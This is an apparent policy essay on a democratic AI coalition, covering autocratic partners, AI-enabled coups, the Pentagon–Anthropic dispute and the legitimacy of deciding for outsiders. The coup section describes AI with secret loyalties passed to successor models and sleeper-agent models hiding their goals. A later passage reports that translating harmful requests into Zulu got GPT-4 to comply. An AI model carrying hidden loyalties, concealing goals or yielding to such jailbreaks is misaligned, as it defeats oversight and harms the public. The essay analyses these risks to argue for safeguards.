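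Good conduct in quiet years would not prove much either. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies buy surveillance AI when they face unrest, so a ruler might follow the rule until he was in danger. The coalition would then have to cut off a partner during a crisis, perhaps with a pro-Chinese faction waiting to take over. Bahrain, which signed the June 2026 statement on AI, crushed mass protests in 2011 with the help of Saudi troops and Emirati police. The United States, which has a naval headquarters there, held up some arms sales, resumed part of them the next year, and lifted its remaining limits on the Bahraini army in 2015.

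### The case for admitting autocracies

Autocracies have things the coalition needs. Kazakhstan has minerals, and Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. The Gulf states have cheap energy and can approve a huge data centre quickly, while American companies often wait years for a connection to the grid. A coalition that refused to deal with any of them would have fewer chips and less electricity, and so probably a smaller lead.

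Supporters of the Gulf projects add that China would fill the gap if America stayed away. American pressure has already led G42 to say, in 2023, that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Chinese competition is also a weaker threat than it sounds, at least for the largest data centres. If Huawei produces only 4% as much processing power as Nvidia, as the estimate cited by Anthropic suggests, it has little to spare for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The United States could therefore ask for much more in return for its chips than it has so far, including limits on how the host country's police use them.

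Democracies have allied with dictatorships before. Portugal was a founding member of NATO in 1949, although it was a dictatorship under António Salazar and the treaty's preamble refers to "the principles of democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law". The other members wanted to use Portugal's Azores islands in the Atlantic as a base. The alliance still achieved its main purpose of deterring a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

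A coalition that includes the UAE could protect democracies from China in the same way. This modest aim doesn't require every member to be free. But such a coalition cannot easily claim that it exists to prevent AI-enabled repression when it supplies the chips needed for it to some autocracies and withholds them from others. The difference between the two groups is their relationship with Washington. A Brazilian official could fairly conclude that the real purpose is to compete with China, and that talk of democracy is a way to recruit countries for that competition.

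Proponents could answer that repression in a small monarchy is a lesser evil than Chinese domination of the world, and they would be right in that it would affect far fewer people. But if AI can make repression permanent, an alliance with a dictator is a more serious commitment than it was in 1949, when Portugal's dictatorship became a founding member of NATO. Portuguese army officers, not NATO, overthrew that dictatorship in 1974, and most of the soldiers sent to stop them refused to fight. If the Emirati security forces came to rely on machines instead of soldiers, the coalition would have helped to remove this way of ending a dictatorship.

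## Whether democracies would turn the same tools on their own citizens

Elected governments also depend on soldiers and officials who refuse some orders. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops into the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out. The commander didn't carry out the order, and many soldiers moved slowly. Within about two and a half hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, attributed the quick vote partly to the soldiers' half-hearted obedience. Drones under the president's control could have cleared the chamber before the lawmakers voted.

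AI makes such refusals less likely partly because it needs so few people to operate. Suppose an illegal operation needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all of them cooperate and stay quiet is 13%. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, that chance rises to 82%. In practice, people influence each other, so the chances aren't independent, but it is also easier to find ten loyal people than 100.

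Leaks have restrained democracies too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, spent years secretly collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Government lawyers considered this lawful, and from 2006 a secret court agreed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, gave journalists proof of the programme. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended the programme. After the leak, the NSA's director announced that he would cut the number of system administrators at the agency by about 90% and automate much of their work.

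### AI-enabled coups

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Forethought worries most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

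One danger is that a leader replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. He might do this without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because of a threat from a rival power. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never specify which takes priority. When the two conflict, some robots obey illegal orders.

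Someone could also build a secret loyalty into an AI system that appears to serve everyone. Forethought thinks company leaders pose the greatest risk here. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them controlled military robots. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they can act on them.

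A few people might also keep the best AI for themselves. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of it. Working around the clock, these copies would do as much work as 5 to 50 billion people.

Each of these advantages could lead to a coup. A president with a loyal robot army could refuse to leave office. A company's leaders could have their AI design and build new weapons, with no employees to raise the alarm, or hack the weapons the army already has. They might need only a small force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. A president could also seize power gradually, using AI to find weaknesses in the constitution, produce propaganda and target opponents.

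Progress on alignment would not remove the danger, because an AI system that reliably follows instructions could follow those of someone plotting a coup. A coalition's lead in AI could make the danger worse. Forethought points out that a coup in the country with the best AI might give the coup's leaders control of the rest of the world. If all the leading laboratories were American and 24 months ahead, as in Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, America's allies would have no comparable AI to help them resist.

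Forethought wants companies to train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test them for secret loyalties, and adopt security rules that even senior executives can't bypass. It also wants several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems. It says governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises them to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and this advice counts against Aschenbrenner's plan.

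Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but it thinks the safeguards could make the risk very low if work starts now. It argues that even powerful people should want them, since none can be sure that somebody else won't seize power. That argument will be much weaker once one company or government is confident of winning.

### Amodei's red lines

Amodei argues that democracies should not use AI in ways that would make them resemble their adversaries. In his January essay, he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He was less strict about autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, because a democracy might need both to defend itself, but he was particularly afraid that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

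In June, Amodei proposed four legal safeguards for the United States. Fully autonomous weapons would have to be subject to courts, legislation and senior officers. A legal panel or the judiciary might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority. Such weapons could in principle follow the law more reliably than soldiers. But in Seoul, no court ruled on martial law before lawmakers voted on it at one in the morning. If the troops there had been autonomous weapons, judges would have had to use the off switch within hours, or the weapons would have had to recognise an illegal order themselves.

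He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including in police work. This rule would be fairly easy to monitor, because people would notice armed drones over a city. But the army would still own drones for use abroad, and a president planning a coup could order them home.

Amodei's third proposal concerns data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. American police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar data from brokers. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it. AI makes this gap more serious because it could combine billions of purchased records into detailed profiles of everyone.

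Finally, anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own. In a tax dispute, this might make the two sides more equal than they are today. It would not help people who don't know an agency is watching them, and the government may be using models too dangerous to give to every defendant.

Amodei's plan would require coalition members to have similar safeguards, so the United States did not qualify when he proposed it. He also argued that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such capable AI. He wants companies to have more internal checks, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

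### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

By then Anthropic was in court over two such limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

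That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that when lawmakers wrote the existing laws, they had not foreseen what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

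On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon might treat Claude as a danger to national security, label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off. Or it might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, to make Anthropic supply it without the limits.

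Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also told every company that did business with the armed forces to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

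The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and the company told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the memorandum that justified the label. In it, he called the company "hostile" and an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

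### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two procurement laws.

| Court | Law behind the label | First ruling | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | A law against sabotage of military computer systems | Blocked the measures, 26 March | For Anthropic, 27 August |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Refused to suspend the label, 8 April | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

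In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. She also found that the company had no fair chance to respond. The law in her case covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and she thought it made no sense to apply that law to a supplier that had openly stated its terms. Anthropic can't change Claude or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it, and can't see what officials ask it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order the wider boycott.

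Lin did not rule that the Pentagon had to buy Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The judges in Washington were much more deferential. In April they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in September the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that its contract allowed. The majority found that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution.

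For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban and the boycott still stands. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work to other models by October.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent later reported that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would threaten every defence contractor. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

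### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument, since American voters elected Trump and not Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority over the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations to support, a future company might refuse to support the defense of an ally.

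*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a careful version of this case. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that judges must still be able to review decisions about national security. But Thayer argues that an army that relies on a company's AI can't plan properly if the company reserves control over lawful uses. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that Anthropic was demanding "an operational veto" and might have built in limits that the government didn't know about (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

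The fear of hidden limits is reasonable, because a company could train its next model to refuse certain tasks without telling anyone, much like the secret loyalties that Forethought describes. But any supplier could do this, including one that had agreed to every clause in the contract. Independent tests and a choice of suppliers would protect the Pentagon better than punishing the company that stated its limits openly.

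Anthropic agrees that the government should make military decisions, and claims only the right not to sell its product for two purposes. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that distrusts Claude can stop buying it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). That is a strong argument against punishing the company, and Lin largely accepted it. But it doesn't establish that a company should decide what the government may do with AI, and Anthropic's stand may also appeal to customers and help its sales.

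However, "all lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The executive branch is the first to interpret the rules that bind it, often in secret, and its lawyers considered the NSA's phone records programme lawful until a court disagreed. An agency that buys location data may not be breaking any law.

Congress could settle the question, since voters elect it and its laws bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by July a defence bill included a provision to stop the Pentagon from calling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The provision would protect a company's right to refuse, but it would not prohibit mass surveillance.

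A right to refuse is also a weaker check on a president when suppliers hold it than when soldiers do. He needs many people to obey if he wants to use the army against a parliament, so a few refusals can stop him, but he needs only one capable supplier to agree if he wants an AI model for surveillance. If five companies could provide it, and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is only 33%.

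Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised his concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Anthropic's refusal made the two uses a public issue, but it did not keep AI away from the Pentagon.

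### American and Chinese control of advanced AI

A Chinese company would have had far less room to refuse. A 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation to cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and no independent court could protect a company that declined. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted his company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history. Ant apologised to investors, and Ma stayed out of public view for about three months.

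Trump and Hegseth also punished a company for criticising the government, as Lin found, so leaders of democracies can want to do this too. But Anthropic sued, and 17 days later it won an order blocking the measures. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges. By April senior White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos. Outsiders had a better chance of stopping the government than they would have had in an autocracy, as with the surveillance systems that Sania and colleagues compared.

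The American arrangement is also dangerous because it leaves a few executives in charge of the most capable models. A Chinese executive would probably find it harder to plot a coup under the Communist Party's supervision. But China's leader already controls the army and the courts, so he could use AI to repress people without a coup.

### Whether checks and balances would survive superintelligence

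Some sceptics think the type of government would stop mattering once somebody had superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it enough power to overwhelm a democracy's institutions. Judges have no troops and rely on officials to carry out their rulings. A president whose machines did all the officials' work could ignore the judges, cancel elections and close newspapers. A coalition of democracies could therefore win the race and still end up with a tyrant from one of its own member countries.

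Aschenbrenner is more optimistic because he thinks it's safer to rely on constitutional institutions with a long record than on the goodwill of a company's chief executive. But that record comes from a time when presidents needed people to carry out their orders, so it's weak evidence about a government that can use AI instead.

The sceptics are probably right about a president who already has a superintelligence that obeys only him. Their argument is weaker for the years before that, when courts, elections and a free press can affect whether he gets one. A judge can block an illegal contract for robot soldiers before the army has them. Reporters can reveal that a president has asked for a model that puts his orders above the law, and voters can then remove him. Even if these checks failed in half of all democracies that built superintelligence, it would still be better for a democracy to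 build it first than for an autocracy whose ruler faces no such checks.

A longer lead is not necessarily better, because it could reduce the danger from abroad while increasing it at home. If it cut the chance of an autocracy dominating the world from 10% to 4% but raised the chance of a successful American coup from 2% to 5%, the total risk of tyranny would fall from about 12% to 9%. If the chance of a coup rose to 10% instead, the total would rise to about 14%. Forethought's safeguards are therefore as important to the case for the coalition as export controls.

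The checks would also have to work quickly. The appeals court in Washington took six and a half months to decide Anthropic's case, and the Pentagon spent that time replacing Claude. Judges also tend to defer to the government in wartime, as this court did in April. Proponents of a coalition say that democracies are in a contest with China that they must not lose. A judge who believed them would have more reason to let a president use AI as he liked.

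## By what right a coalition would decide for everyone else

Even if everyone could trust the coalition's members with powerful AI, the members would still need a right to decide for people who had no part in choosing them. An American rule could keep a hospital in Senegal from getting chips, even though its staff and patients have no vote in American elections.

The coalition could claim the right to decide for everyone else on four grounds: that the people it binds have agreed (consent), that they had a say in the decision even if they lost (inclusion), that the decision produces better results than any alternative, or that the coalition is defending itself. The coalition plans to do three different things, and a ground that justifies one may not justify the others.

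| Ground | Defending members | Denying chips to outsiders | Pressing autocracies to democratise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Members agree | Outsiders don't | Rulers refuse, and their subjects can't safely answer |
| Inclusion | Members have a say | Outsiders have none | Rulers and subjects have none |
| Good results | Likely, if it deters attack | Depends on who goes without | Doubtful |
| Self-defence | Yes | Only against a country that threatens members | Hardly ever |

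### Consent and the freedom to stay out

Defending members is the easy case. Estonia asked to join NATO, and the alliance doesn't need Russia's permission to protect it.

There is also a good argument that the coalition needs nobody's consent to deny chips to outsiders. A company that declines to sell to a customer isn't governing that customer, and Anthropic relied on this distinction in its dispute with the Pentagon. On this view, the coalition is only choosing its trading partners and makes no rules for anyone else.

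That argument works better for one seller among many than for a group that controls nearly the whole supply. It also doesn't describe the American rules, which bind foreigners. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company may need an American licence to supply chips to a data centre in Malaysia if the data centre rents enough computing power to Chinese customers.

Consent means less when a country has no tolerable alternative. In his June essay, Amodei wanted to make it "less and less attractive" to be outside the coalition. A May 2026 commentary from George Mason University accused American policymakers of hoping to exploit their advantage in chips while keeping the rest of the world in a weak negotiating position. The State Department's draft warning against joining both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation is consistent with that accusation. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture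 of Global AI* (2026) points out that neither group is a settled bloc yet, so many governments can still bargain with both sides.

The more effectively the coalition denies chips to outsiders, the less a country's decision to join shows that it freely consented, because it had no other way to get them. The coalition could reduce this problem by guaranteeing enough computing power for hospitals and schools to any country that stayed out and threatened nobody.

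### Who has a claim to be heard

The principle behind inclusion is that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) think the principle's simplicity explains much of its appeal.

*Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, argues that the principle of giving a say to everyone a decision affects goes much further than people expect. To adapt his reasoning, suppose the coalition is voting on whether to share chips with Senegal. Sharing them would clearly affect the Senegalese. If the coalition refuses, nothing in Senegal changes, and it could say that the Senegalese were unaffected and had no right to take part. But the result of the vote would then determine who had been entitled to vote, so Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone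 whom any possible outcome might affect. That gives nearly everybody a claim to a say in nearly everything.

For most decisions, such as where to build a bus station, this seems absurd. It is more reasonable for decisions about powerful AI, because a country that hurries to build it could lose control of it and harm people anywhere.

Nobody is about to create a world electorate. As alternatives, Goodin considered having countries limit their own power to harm outsiders or compensate the outsiders they harm. Spacefaring countries have accepted a duty to compensate since 1972, under a treaty that makes them liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. A coalition could likewise promise to pay for damage caused by AI systems that escape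 from its members' laboratories.

Taken literally, though, the principle would give an attacker a vote on the victim's defences, since they affect him. It needs to exclude people whose only interest in a decision is in hurting somebody. That would exclude a general planning to invade Taiwan, but not the hospital in Senegal.

The principle also has limits when everyone takes part. Goodin (2011) argued in *Democratically Binding* that democracy could ideally extend the vote to anyone at all, but that its own logic restricts what people may vote on. By similar reasoning, even a unanimous world assembly could not authorise permanent repression, because that would stop people from changing their minds at the next vote.

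### Good results and earlier leagues of democracies

Hardly any international institution has the consent of everyone it affects, or gives them all a vote. In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane therefore proposed an easier test. A legitimate institution doesn't have to be fully just, but it must avoid serious injustice, do roughly what it claims to do, and provide benefits that people couldn't get without it. It should also share reliable information, let outsiders see enough to hold it to account, and be able to revise its goals.

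An AI coalition might benefit people in every country, for example if its intelligence agencies stopped terrorists from releasing an engineered virus. Such benefits count for less if another feasible institution would do the job much better. The coalition would do worse at keeping to its stated purpose if it claimed to oppose AI-enabled repression while supplying chips to the UAE. It would also struggle to be open, because its most dangerous models would be secret.

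Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) had already proposed a role for a coalition of democracies in deciding on military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent. A government that wanted to act would go to the UN Security Council first, and could turn to the coalition if the Council refused. The government would have to present its evidence beforehand and let an independent body check it afterwards. If this system had existed in 2003, the American and British governments would have had to account for finding no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

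In 2006 John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, two Princeton scholars of international relations, proposed a permanent "concert of democracies" in *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law*. Its members would have promised not to use force against each other, and the group could have approved military action when the Security Council was deadlocked. John McCain adopted a version of the idea, a "League of Democracies", for his 2008 presidential campaign.

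Thomas Carothers, an American expert on democracy promotion, objected that year that democracies don't share a foreign policy just because they hold elections. India, Brazil and South Africa often disagreed with Washington. He expected much of the world to see the league as an American project, especially after Iraq, and pointed out that many problems couldn't be solved without help from autocracies. His first objection has held up well. Brazil, Germany and India abstained when the Security Council voted in 2011 to authorise force in Libya.

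By then Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical too. Elected leaders answer to their own voters, so they may underestimate the harm an intervention does to foreigners. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a military alliance against them, and the quarrel could damage cooperation on trade or climate change.

Buchanan and Keohane now preferred a contract that a fragile democracy would sign in advance. It would let named partners intervene if someone overthrew the elected government by force. The partners' right to act would come from the signing country's consent. They thought the contract would be most useful in Africa, where between a fifth and a third of constitutional changes of leader had been followed by a coup attempt within four years. Nine of the Security Council's 15 members could vote to cancel a contract, and no country could veto the cancellation.

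Members of an AI coalition could adapt this idea to the danger of AI-enabled coups. They could agree now that if anyone seized power by force in a member country, the others would stop sending it chips and parts for chipmaking machines. The agreement would do little unless it bound the United States, because a coup there could give the people who seized power control of the best AI. It would be less useful against a leader who took power gradually. Buchanan and Keohane excluded "creeping authoritarianism" from their contracts because outsiders can't reliably tell when an elected government has become authoritarian.

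### How far self-defence goes

A country under attack doesn't need the attacker's consent to defend itself, but it can use force before an attack only within limits. Lawyers often cite a test from the dispute over the burning of the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, which requires the need for such force to be "instant, overwhelming".

A Chinese army with powerful AI doesn't meet that test, because it doesn't yet exist. But denying chips to China isn't a use of force, and refusing to arm a possible enemy requires much less evidence than bombing one. Bauschard complains that Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. That would be a decisive objection to attacking a Chinese data centre, but it is a weaker objection to export controls, which a government can lift if it finds it was wrong.

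Even so, embargoes can do harm. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941 to restrain its conquests, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later.

Self-defence also limits who can be denied chips. It can justify withholding them from the Chinese army and companies likely to supply it, and checking shipments to Malaysia if smugglers operate there. It can't justify keeping a Senegalese hospital short of chips to make coalition membership more attractive, because the hospital threatens nobody. It also doesn't establish that democracies may set the rules for everyone's AI, a role that Anthropic's May paper gives them.

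Pressing autocracies to democratise is even harder to defend on this ground. Established democracies almost never fight each other, so proponents could argue that a democratic China would make everyone safer. But Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found in the 1990s that countries that were democratising could be especially prone to war. The demand itself might also cause a conflict, since a dictator who expects prison after losing an election has little to lose by fighting. A coalition that only wanted safety would do better to seek limits on weapons and leave the dictator in office.

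### Whether liberal countries should tolerate decent autocracies

The American philosopher John Rawls gave a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the danger of war. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal countries should tolerate some societies that aren't democratic, which he called "decent". A decent society isn't aggressive and respects basic human rights. Its government consults representatives of different groups and takes their objections seriously, but it doesn't give every citizen an equal vote. His example was an invented Muslim country called Kazanistan.

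Rawls thought liberal governments should not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a decent society change. He even thought it unreasonable for them to offer subsidies to encourage such a society to become more liberal. This counts against the offer to share AI's benefits in Amodei's 2024 plan, at least if the coalition used it to get a country like Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent society, to hold elections.

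Governments that violate basic human rights get no such protection. Rawls allowed sanctions against them and, in grave cases, intervention. The mass detentions in Xinjiang are enough to exclude China from his category of decent societies. A follower of Rawls could therefore support sanctions to end the detentions, but would have to oppose sanctions to force elections if China became a decent society.

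Amodei's June plan, which doesn't clearly require elections, is closer to Rawls than the 2024 version was. But few autocrats could accept its safeguards, such as courts or legislatures that can restrain autonomous weapons, without giving up much of their power.

Kok-Chor Tan and other critics objected that Rawls protects societies at the expense of the individuals in them. A dissident in Kazanistan might want the vote, but liberal countries would have promised not to press the government to grant it.

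### People who never chose their rulers

Autocrats who say the coalition has no mandate have none from their own people either. Open Society Foundations (2005) pointed out that democracies treat such rulers inconsistently, because at home they believe that authority comes from the consent of the governed, while international law still generally recognises whoever has effective control of a country.

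Rulers have a weaker objection to the coalition's terms when their people never chose them. Xi Jinping, for example, can't claim to speak for 1.4 billion people who have never had a free vote on his leadership. But his lack of a mandate doesn't give the coalition the right to decide for them.

The coalition would have trouble learning what people in China want, because fear makes their answers unreliable. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that more than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but between 50% and 70% did when the survey hid individual answers. The researchers thought even the lower figures were probably too high. The results also don't show how many of the party's opponents would want foreigners to cut off China's supply of chips.

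Black South Africans under apartheid could say more clearly than Chinese citizens can now whether they wanted outside pressure on their government. In 1959 Albert Luthuli, the president of the African National Congress, called for an international boycott of his own country. He accepted that it would hurt the people it was meant to help, but thought it was worth the hardship. China has no opposition organisation that could make such a request. A Chinese dissident might want the police to have fewer chips and the hospitals to have more, but export controls can't easily keep chips from the police without also keeping them from hospitals.

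The possibility of permanent repression gives the coalition a better argument. John Stuart Mill wrote in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that foreigners should not normally free a people from its own rulers, because people who hadn't won their freedom themselves probably wouldn't keep it. If AI made it impossible for even the bravest people to free themselves, this reason for not intervening would no longer apply.

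Mill also made an exception to his rule against intervention where foreign forces were keeping a tyrant in power. A modern version might apply to a ruler whose police depended on foreign chips, though it would apply as much to a Gulf ruler who bought American chips as to an African ruler who bought Chinese ones.

Mill's argument supports stopping a ruler from getting the means to make his rule permanent, so that his people can still choose a different government later. It doesn't entitle the coalition to choose one for them now. Judging by the earlier estimate of China's computing power, chip controls alone might not stop such a ruler.

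### What the excluded countries object to

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, replied to Amodei's June essay in an article for the Toda Peace Institute. He welcomed its call for binding regulation but thought the international part failed by Amodei's own standards. An engineered virus would infect people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition. Health systems with few spare beds and power grids with poor cyber defences, many of them in developing countries, would suffer most. Yet the essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of AI's benefits.

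Ryan also thinks a closed group can't verify much. Inspectors need to look where the danger is, including in rivals' laboratories. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were designed for rivals as well as friends. He adds that democracies in particular lose standing when they write rules for other people without letting them take part.

Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to Ryan's position by proposing coordination with authoritarian governments, and in the November sequel he applauded the White House for setting up the incident hotline with China. He still wants to keep the export controls, and neither the coordination nor the hotline would give Senegal a say in the coalition's decisions.

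The history of nuclear weapons is also less favourable to Ryan than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons and forbids everyone else to build any, which is a large part of why India never signed it. After India's 1974 test, the main suppliers of nuclear technology formed a closed group to coordinate their export rules. So governments used a broad treaty and an exclusive group together, and an AI coalition could do the same. But the suppliers' group included the United States' main rival, the Soviet Union, as a founding member.

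Aditya Vashistha, who leads a programme on global AI at Cornell University, makes a similar complaint about both superpowers. Vashistha (2026) argues in a TIME essay, *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

Testing shows why having a say matters. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, complied with fewer than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English. They could get it to comply with 79% by translating the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Testers who spoke Zulu might have noticed this weakness sooner. A country that joined the American coalition or its Chinese rival would have this kind of influence only if its experts helped to design the tests.

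### The veto and the alternatives

The coalition's best reply is that institutions open to every state let autocracies block action against themselves. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. Such a council would be a poor defence against AI-enabled repression.

But autocracies couldn't have won that vote alone. Eleven governments abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. If those three had supported the debate, it would have gone ahead by 20 votes to 19. A coalition that wants to win such votes has a strong reason to treat these countries as partners in making the rules.

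A universal body also doesn't have to give anyone a veto. The IAEA's board decides by vote, and in 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with China and Russia in the majority. The Security Council then had to decide on sanctions, which its permanent members could veto. An AI agency built the same way could inspect laboratories and publish its findings. Its members might have to punish violations on their own, and a coalition of democracies could do that.

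Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in AI's capabilities. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central role in setting standards. His proposed international body would certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* names UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who have called for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

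Neither superpower seems ready for a universal agreement with inspections. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. In 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft agreement on checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons. Ryan cites this case as a reason to start designing inspections early. It also shows that a democracy can block a universal agreement as effectively as an autocracy can.

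*An open coalition of middle powers.* Countries other than the United States and China could cooperate without waiting for either. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, which summarizes a *Foreign Affairs* article, says they can align with one superpower, play the two against each other or build more of their own technology. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge argues that a group can also gain influence by hosting talks, citing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which works with Washington on technical standards and with Beijing on its governance initiative.

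A group of middle powers would have bargaining power if it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because neither superpower can easily replace their chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips. But these countries depend on American protection, which limits how hard they can bargain.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a partly encouraging precedent. Canada led the effort, and more than 160 countries joined even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Middle powers may keep to an agreement on AI until one of them feels seriously threatened by a country outside it.

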